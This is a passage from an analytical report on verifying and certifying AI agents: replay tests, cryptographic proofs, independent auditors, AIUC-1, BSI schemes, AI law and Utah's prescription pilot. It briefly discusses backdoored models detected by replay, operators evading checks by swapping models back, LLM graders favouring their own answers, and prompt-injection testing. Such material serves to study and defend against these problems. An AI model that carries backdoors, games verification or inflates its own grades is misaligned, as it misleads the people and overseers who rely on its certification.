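To check whether an agent is running a cheaper model than the one certified, a verifier can rerun some of the agent's work. The verifier gives the certified model the same input and settings, then compares its output with what the agent delivered.

This works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, using settings meant to remove randomness, and measured the share of positions where two answers had the same character. A score of 1 means the answers are identical.

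| Comparison | Average match |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | 0.392 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Models from different providers | 0.114 |

A verifier could easily recognize Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kimi K2.5's answers are barely more similar to its own earlier answers than to those of another company's model. This is partly because the similarity measure compares characters position by position. One extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later character, so two answers with the same meaning can get a very low score.

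Zhou looked for the cut-off that, across all nine models together, best separated pairs of answers from the same model from pairs from different models. At that cut-off, the share of substitutes missed and the share of false alarms add up to about 43%, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Nine models answering 100 prompts ten times each should also produce 9,000 answers, but Zhou reports 5,400 and doesn't explain the difference.

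More comparisons help. Suppose a substitute would give a noticeably different answer to a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. It passes $n$ independent comparisons with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If it passes all of them, the verifier can say with 99% confidence that

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

With 50 comparisons, the limit on the share of answers that differ from the certified model's is about 9%, and with 200 it is 2.3%. For a company with 600 contracts a year, even 2.3% could mean up to about 14 different answers, and one of those might concern unlimited liability. These limits hold only if the comparisons resemble the real work and the operator doesn't switch back to the certified model when it suspects a check.

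The rule may be too strict for honest operators. If the right model passes each comparison 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of passing 50 in a row. A verifier would do better to measure how often the genuine model matches itself, then check whether the agent's match rate is well below that.

Zhou also tested the method on backdoored versions of three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. With only ten prompts, replay detected about 99% of the backdoored versions, because the extra training had also changed their answers to ordinary questions. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest operator.

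Replay can also miss a change that the provider makes. If the provider replaces the model behind a public name, the verifier's request goes to the replacement too, so the two answers match. To notice the change, the verifier would need answers it stored at the time of certification.

### Proving that a model earned its score

A relying party may also doubt that the certified model produced the score in its credential. In principle, a developer can prove this without revealing the model. The developer publishes a hash of the model and the examiner publishes a hash of the test, so neither can substitute a different one later. The developer then gives one cryptographic proof that this model produced each answer and another that the answers earn the stated score under the marking rule.

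The difficulty is the amount of computation. Zhou compares several methods, using a figure from another system, BAID, for the most demanding one.

| Method | What it shows | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the certificate | The tools match the signed record | 97 microseconds |
| Replaying the work | The answer resembles the certified model's answer | One more run of the model |
| Proof of a replay comparison | Two hidden answers are similar enough | 0.17 seconds for about 1,000 characters |
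| Proof of the whole computation | The certified model produced the answer | About 120 seconds per answer for a model with 7 billion parameters |

The third method requires few resources because it proves little. It lets a verifier confirm that two confidential answers match without reading them, but it doesn't prove that the certified model wrote either one. The verifier must trust whoever replayed the work to establish that.

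The last method does prove which model answered. Suppose the test has 120 contracts and the agent calls its model 20 times for each. At 120 seconds per proof, the 2,400 proofs would take 80 hours if the developer made them one at a time. That might be acceptable for an annual certificate, but the 120 seconds is for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Proofs for a larger one would take longer.

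Protected hardware would be much faster, because the chip signs a report of what it ran instead of proving every step, but the verifier must trust the chip's maker. Zhou notes that most online language model services don't yet offer such hardware.

These methods are also less useful when people do the marking. If two lawyers judge whether a review is correct, a mathematical proof can show which model wrote the review but not that the lawyers were right. The lawyers can only sign their verdict. A developer could also run the test 20 times and present a genuine proof of only the best result. To prevent this, the examiner could register each attempt before it begins and publish all the results. Even then, the score is evidence of fitness for a role only if the test is valid.

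### What official standards cover

As of the end of 2026, standards bodies have settled much of the technology for signing statements about agents. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports that W3C's format for verifiable credentials became a full standard in May 2025, as one of seven related documents. X.509, which Zhou extends, comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A2A's card signatures use a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SHA-256, the hash function that Zhou and *AgentDID* use.

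These standards let someone check who signed a statement and whether anyone has altered it, and some can also carry permissions. None of them defines a test of competence. W3C's format comes closest, since an issuer can put any claim into a credential, including a benchmark score. But the standard doesn't specify which benchmark to use, how many tasks are enough or what score an agent needs for a particular job.

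Some changes to agent protocols make certificates easier to use. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that, since the July revision, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. A hash of that list therefore identifies what every client should see, though it doesn't show whether the tools work.

The lack of a common standard for competence matters most when software reads the credentials. One laboratory might write "contract review: passed" after testing an agent on 120 difficult contracts, with two lawyers marking the answers. Another might write the same words after testing an agent on ten easy contracts. Both signatures would be valid, and a program that checked only for the word "passed" would treat the two agents as equally qualified. The relying party has to decide which laboratories the program should accept, so it needs to know how each one tests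 and who pays it.

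## Self-certification and independent examiners

A valid signature shows which laboratory vouches for an agent, but a laboratory can belong to the agent's maker, to a customer or to neither. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines the vocabulary of product assessment, separates the three cases:

- **First-party assessment:** whoever supplies the product examines it. If the maker of the contract-reviewing agent tests it and declares that it meets the requirements, the maker has certified itself.
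- **Second-party assessment:** somebody with a user's interest examines it. The manufacturer did this when it tried the agent on 120 of its own contracts.
- **Third-party assessment:** a body that neither supplies the product nor has a user's interest in it does the examining.

A second party, such as a firm that uses the agent, has the best motive to examine it well, because it suffers if the agent is bad. But a small firm without a lawyer can't examine an AI contract reviewer, so it has to rely on the supplier or a third party. The standard requires the third party to be independent of the supplier, but in practice the supplier often chooses and pays it.

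### The case for self-certification

The best argument for letting makers certify their own agents has three premises:

1. The maker knows most about the agent. It has the training data, the failed versions and the records of what went wrong.
2. The maker can test quickly and cheaply.
3. The maker is liable for harm, so it has a reason to test honestly.

Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take back the certification work it leaves to manufacturers. Outside examiners of AI systems would also have less time, because developers replace their models much faster than Boeing replaces its aircraft. An examination that takes two months may describe a model that is no longer sold.

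The first premise is mostly true, but a maker's knowledge helps a relying party only if the maker shares it. Makers also overlook some problems. A developer that never considered that an annex might be missing, for example, will not train its agent to notice or test whether it does.

Self-certification is cheap for the maker but may be expensive overall. If 200 clinics distrust a maker's certificate and each spends $20,000 on its own test, they spend $4 million in total. A single $100,000 examination that they all trusted would save them $3.9 million. Mittal makes the same point about attestation, where one party's careful evaluation can serve many callers.

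Liability is the weakest of the three premises. Suppose releasing an agent would earn its developer $10 million and cause $40 million of harm. If victims can trace the harm and win in only one case in ten, the developer expects to pay $4 million, so it still gains from the release. The developer may also go bankrupt before any victim wins.

Self-certification works better when somebody checks afterwards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, for example, but the regulator buys some and tests them.

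### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after MCAS responded to false readings, killing 346 people.

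The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the committee, Boeing employees with duties to the FAA knew about the session and didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees with such duties said they had perceived undue pressure.

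Boeing knew more about its aircraft than anyone else, as the argument for self-certification assumes, but the knowledge stayed inside the company. The people who should have passed it on depended on Boeing for their salaries.

One disaster doesn't show that delegation usually fails. Flying became extremely safe during decades when the FAA delegated a great deal, and nobody counts the faults that company engineers caught. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and forbade managers to interfere with their work. An AI developer could copy part of this by letting its evaluation team report directly to an outside body, with no way for management to block it.

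### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside examiners aren't enough if they need the goodwill of the firm they examine. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

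- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

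Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the old system just attracted worse auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, probably because they expected the regulator to see true readings.

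Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of good and bad auditors would be. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An engineer can also easily repeat a smoke measurement the next day, whereas repeating a judgement on 120 contracts would take a second team of lawyers.

A directory of AI agents could still copy most of the design. It could charge every maker the same fee, assign examiners at random so that makers couldn't choose a lenient one, and send a fifth of the agents to a second examiner.

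### AI developers marking their own work

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself the year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and declared the result itself.

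Several of these measurements show how much OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever. None of this shows that the work was good. For example, an agent that spent all night repeating a mistake would increase both the computing and workday figures.

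OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded in sessions where the outcome could be established. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, much less than "a few days", still needed at least one human intervention.

The results leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may affect the success rate. Suppose agents succeed in 50 of 100 sessions, fail in 20 and leave an unclear result in 30. The reported success rate would be $50/70$, or 71%. If all the unclear sessions were failures, the true rate would be 50%.

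OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It concedes that its computing power has also grown and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. It also says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its claim is more modest than the word "researcher" suggests, and may well be true, but an outsider would need the tasks, the session records and the classifier's outputs to check it.

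Later that month, Anthropic published its own figure, the R&D Automation Index, which puts the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work.

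Anthropic calls its index a prototype and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. It also stresses that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index with third-party validation.

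The result depends heavily on the line between AL3 and AL4. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and the rater wrongly moves one AL3 task in ten up to AL4, a reported 26% corresponds to a true figure of about 19%. The records may also make the ratings too high, because agents leave long logs while a researcher who solves the problem on a walk leaves nothing in Slack. Still, an error of this size could hardly make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%.

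It isn't clear whether Anthropic's interests favor a high figure or a low one. A high figure may impress investors, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. A high figure also supports its chief executive's call to slow AI development, but it may invite regulation. A reader who knows only that Anthropic is an interested party can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

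### When a model grades its own kind

Another reason to be cautious about self-certification is that an AI system may favour its own answers when grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a general bias.

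In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) tested whether models favor their own writing because they recognize it. They asked models which of two news summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better or worse, and the models' preference for their own work rose and fell with this ability. This suggests that the preference comes partly from recognition, although training can change other things as well.

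A model that prefers its own answers may be right to, because some models write better answers than others. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on problems whose answers a program could check, including mathematics and code. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers. But they still tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong, which is when an examiner matters most.

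These experiments all used old models and asked which answer was better. Anthropic instead asked its models who had led a piece of work, so a preference for familiar prose might not affect the ratings. The company could check by giving a few hundred of the same records to human raters and to another developer's model. If all three produced similar figures, self-preference would no longer be a serious worry, though gaps in the records would affect all of them.

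### METR's examination of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and let them interview staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, he adds, so the finding deserves a little extra weight.

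METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that examined only itself would have had little reason to publish that second opinion.

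The main weakness is that few people can check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the examiners had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply ETV Bharat reprints, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger.

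That argument is reasonable, and it also suits Anthropic commercially. An outside reader has to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed. This is still better than having to trust Anthropic's, since METR doesn't sell the models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from philanthropies, though AI companies give it free computing credits. METR also depends on those companies for access, because it can examine only what they agree to show it.

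Anthropic plans to go further and give evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and expects them to report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. Using several organisations should help, because if one reports too leniently, another may contradict it. How much it helps will depend on who can end the evaluators' contracts and who can edit their reports.

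### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to an examination of a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the certification in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They include protection against prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, and against actions the agent has no authority to take.

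AIUC and an accounting or audit firm divide the work. According to Schellman (2026), the first such firm, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes detailed reports. Sensiba (2026), another auditor, says this evidence includes the agent's production code, settings and logs. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Because an agent's model may change several times a year, this is much better than a single test.

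The tests consist of more than 5,000 attempts to make the agent misbehave, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks, its failure rate on attacks of that kind would be below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. But a real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and will keep trying until one works. An agent that resists every attack may also calculate refunds wrongly.

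The vendor has considerable influence over the examination. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, much as in Gujarat before the experiment. It can meet some safety and society requirements with documents alone.

AIUC also helps candidates pass. According to an article by Schellman on the Cloud Security Alliance website, AIUC's team first looks for gaps, then works with the vendor to close them, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Closing gaps makes agents safer, but a team that has spent a month helping a vendor may find it awkward to fail that vendor.

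AIUC, which wrote the AIUC-1 standard, also accredits the auditors for it. Sensiba obtained full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer service company. By contrast, for ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, accreditation bodies separate from the standard's author check the certifiers. Sensiba also reports a new collaboration between AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. This collaboration could in time provide some outside control.

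### The insurance argument

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that there is a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

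AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent caused a loss. Unlike insurers, the rating agencies were not obliged to cover investors' losses, although Standard & Poor's and Moody's later paid well over $100 million each to settle lawsuits by the pension fund CalPERS. The founders' reply is good in principle. As with warranties, a certification is more credible when the examiner has to pay for its mistakes.

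Whether it works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, says that AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's business. Zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, the show notes for an interview with an AIUC co-founder, names Lloyd's of London as the insurance market involved. Suppose that certifying a doubtful agent brings AIUC $60,000 in fees and commission, and that the agent will cause $100,000 in expected claims. If AIUC pays the claims itself, it loses $40,000 by issuing the certificate. If a partner pays 90% of them, AIUC gains $50,000. The partner would then have the reason to be strict, but it could demand better tests or leave only after it noticed the losses.

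Even an insurer that bears every loss can accept a lax certificate if it knows how risky the agent is, because it can charge a risky vendor more. Customers see the same certificate whether the agent is risky or safe, so they could learn more from the premium, the limit on claims and the exclusions than from the certificate. Insurance also covers only harm for which somebody makes a valid claim, and a bad contract review may never lead to one.

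For now, AIUC-1 is reasonable evidence that somebody tested an agent's defences. A buyer should ask which model version and tools the certificate covers. The buyer should also request the latest quarterly results, as Zeltser suggests, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### BSI's schemes

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessments on October 14, 2026. BSI is older and much larger than AIUC, and it has no obvious stake in insuring the agents. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each assessment covers.

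| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, models and data, following the EU AI Act | Preparation for official assessment |
| Language model applications | Performance of the finished application, including correct answers, factual consistency and summaries | A report of results, strengths and weaknesses |
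| Product risk management | How the developer finds and controls risks | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's mark |

The second scheme is the most useful for judging competence. It tests the application with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, so the tested system is close to the agent that will do the work. To test a contract reviewer, BSI would still need lawyers to mark the answers, and contracts like the manufacturer's. Under the third scheme, a developer that manages risks carefully could get a certificate even if its agent is mediocre at its job.

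The schemes share one weakness with AIUC-1, since the organisation that wants the assessment is BSI's customer. BSI supports its launch with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after external validation. BSI sells such validation, so it has an interest in quoting this figure, which doesn't show that the validation deserves the trust. BSI also has a stake in AIUC's approach, since it offers the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* too.

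### Who checks the examiner?

An independent examiner can be careless or corrupt, and a second examiner who checks the first may have the same faults. Mittal proposes ways to make an examiner's work checkable without giving anyone final authority.

The first is to publish a reproducible record. If an examiner states which test it ran and with which settings, and signs the full transcript, readers need to trust it less, because anyone can repeat the test and expose an invented result. But developers can train on a public test, which is why the manufacturer kept its 120 contracts secret. A second examiner could hold a copy of the secret test and repeat a sample of it, and the first could publish the test after retiring it.

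A public log of certificates would make it harder to hide bad ones. Websites adopted such logs after intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates for Google and others in 2011. The logs can't prevent a false certificate, but they let its victim find it. Mittal concedes that a log exposes fabrication but misses subtle bias in the choice of tests. For example, an examiner who always leaves out scanned contracts could publish everything and still make the agent look more capable than it is.

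Examiners could also post a bond, which they would lose to a harmed customer if a repeated test showed that they had inflated a result. If an examiner gains $g$ from an inflated certificate, and somebody repeats a share $q$ of its tests and always catches inflation, the bond $B$ deters it when

$$qB > g$$

An examiner who gains $50,000 needs a bond of more than $1 million if others repeat 5% of its tests, and more than $250,000 if they repeat 20%, the rate used in Gujarat. Large bonds favour large examiners. They also don't punish an examiner who honestly made a test that was too easy.

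Comparing an examiner's certifications with later results is the most fundamental check, because it doesn't need a higher authority to vouch for the examiner. Customers see how certified agents perform and trust the examiner less if the agents do worse than promised. Suppose an examiner certifies that an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, but the agent actually succeeds on 85%. A customer who checks 100 independent tasks and complains if at least ten fail will catch the exaggeration about 94% of the time, and would wrongly accuse an accurate examiner about 3% of the time.

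Rare critical errors take much longer to detect. An agent certified to make a critical error in one case in 1,000, but which actually makes one in 200, has about a 37% chance of making none in its first 200 cases. When errors do appear, the customer must also rule out other causes, such as a new model version or harder work. Errors in contract clauses that matter only in a dispute years later may be discovered after the examiner has closed. Mittal acknowledges that where nobody can reproduce a capability test cheaply, attestation again rests on authority alone.

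These checks are worth combining because they catch different faults. Repeating some of the tests catches fabricated results early, and later outcomes can show that an honestly run test measured the wrong thing. Neither check helps much if customers keep their failures private. Clinics that shared a record of outcomes would identify a weak examiner much sooner than each would from its own experience.

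### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to show that a system conforms before selling it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, the provider does this by internal control, and no outside body has to test the system. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

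Biometric systems have stricter rules. A provider may use internal control only if it fully applies the official standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent examiner that a member state has designated. AI in products such as medical devices is subject to the rules for those products, which often also require a notified body. An agent that recommends treatment for a patient would usually be in this group.

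None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has moved the deadline for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Biometric Update reports. For AI in regulated products, the deadline is August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Examiners are also still getting ready. BSI is working towards designation as a notified body under the Act, and until then it can only help customers prepare. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, in March, but DEKRA has not announced designation either.

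American proposals deal more with the examiners. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence against certain lawsuits for injury or damage. That would have been a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have weakened liability when a lenient examiner certified a model that should have failed. The bill also risked repeating the problem with Gujarat's old system, because developers could choose which organisation certified them.

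California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by them. A public list with complaints attached would make it harder for a disgraced auditor to start again, though enrolment would not show that an auditor understands medicine or contract law. Illinois's SB 315 seems instead to address how companies that build frontier models manage the most serious risks.

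On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce it in court. Its value will depend on whether the companies let their auditors publish unwelcome findings, as METR did.

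### Auditing a developer and examining an agent

An audit of a developer and an examination of an agent for a role can both be labeled "independent", but they assess different things. The auditor checks whether the company protects its models from theft, watches its agents and follows its own safety policy, while the examiner checks whether one agent, with a particular model, scaffold and set of permissions, does the work well enough.

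METR's conclusion that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low therefore gives a clinic almost no information about how well an agent built on one of those models renews prescriptions. The agent may miss a drug interaction without endangering anyone outside the clinic. Conversely, an agent could pass every prescription-renewal test while its developer ignores signs that the underlying model attacks other companies' computers.

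A clinic can still use an audit of the developer. If the auditor has confirmed that the company records every model change and reports incidents promptly, the clinic has more reason to expect a warning before the model behind its tested agent changes. It should rely more cautiously on the developer's own test scores, unless the auditor repeated some of the tests.

A European manufacturer that wants an AI agent to review supplier contracts will probably find that no official assessment applies, because ordinary commercial contract review is not among the EU AI Act's high-risk uses. The company could buy a BSI performance test and ask whether the vendor holds AIUC-1 certification. To learn how the agent handles the company's contracts, it would still have to supply those contracts and someone who can mark the answers.

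## Licences and supervised practice

In licensed professions, customers don't have to test a candidate's knowledge themselves. A patient seeing a new doctor in Utah can rely on the state, which has licensed the doctor and can take the licence away. No American state appears to have licensed an AI system as a doctor, but Utah has been trying out one part of licensing, supervised practice, on an AI agent that renews prescriptions.

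### The parts of a licence

An American doctor normally spends four years at medical school, passes a national examination in several parts and works for at least a year under senior doctors. After that, she answers to a state board, which can demand her records and revoke her licence. Some parts of this system carry over to an AI agent better than others.

| Part of a doctor's licence | Closest equivalent for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
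|---|---|---|
| Education | The developer's account of how it trained the model | Poorly, because no known training guarantees what a medical degree does |
| Examination | A test on cases like those in the role | Partly, because a pass is weak evidence of abilities the test leaves out |
| Supervised practice | Real cases that a professional checks | Well, as long as the agent stays the same |
| Duty to a regulator | Reports, records and inspections | Well, but the company owes the duty |
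| Threat of losing the licence | Withdrawal of permission | It stops the agent, but the company bears the loss |

Taking away a doctor's licence protects patients and deters other doctors, who don't want to lose their livelihoods. Withdrawing an AI agent's permission may protect patients better, since one order can stop every copy. But it deters only those who would lose something, and there is no good evidence that a model cares about its permission. Deterrence therefore requires a penalty for the company, or for a person whose own licence is at stake.

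How much the company loses from a suspension depends on its other plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, charged $4 per renewal at launch. If it handled 2,000 renewals a month, a suspension would cost it only $8,000 a month in fees. But its founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, who would probably notice if Utah shut the system down.

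*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, lists several long-term models, including one that would license an AI system much as a physician is licensed. Under this model, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce its rules from then on.

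### What the law allows now

Most new laws in this area limit what an AI system may call itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers and operators from using words that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The ban covers both advertising and the system's output to users. Health licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. A California board could therefore act against a character like Emilie without proving that a chatbot practised medicine, which Pennsylvania is trying to prove. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI systems from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on their own.

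These laws don't offer an AI system any way to qualify. The federal Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 as H.R. 238, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state concerned had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill doesn't specify what evidence a state should require. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and doesn't appear to have left the committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

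State and federal law technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah Code (2024) defines such an agreement as one that lets a participant use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it. Utah's agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. This is much narrower than a doctor's licence, which covers nearly all of medicine for as long as she keeps it.

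### How Utah's pilot works

Doctronic runs an AI system that talks to patients about their health. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month agreement with Utah's AI office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept the word "draft" in its title after everyone had signed. A renewal works as follows:

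1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system compares the photograph with pharmacy records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the records show a newer dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The system asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
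4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The system must also refer any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside its guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The original list had about 190 drugs. They include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives, steroids such as prednisone and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Controlled substances and injections are excluded.

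Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases. These are the terms that the parties signed:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the difference to an amendment. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. Every move to Phase Two also needs the office's approval.

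The amendment matters because 250 mixed cases might include only five for blood thinners. Even if the system got all five right, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%.

It is less clear who would be punished for a bad renewal. The office points out that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and that the licensing standards for professionals in its pilots remain "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A doctor in that position would therefore have little reason to fear losing her licence. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so most of the pressure to avoid bad renewals falls on Doctronic.

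### The first five months

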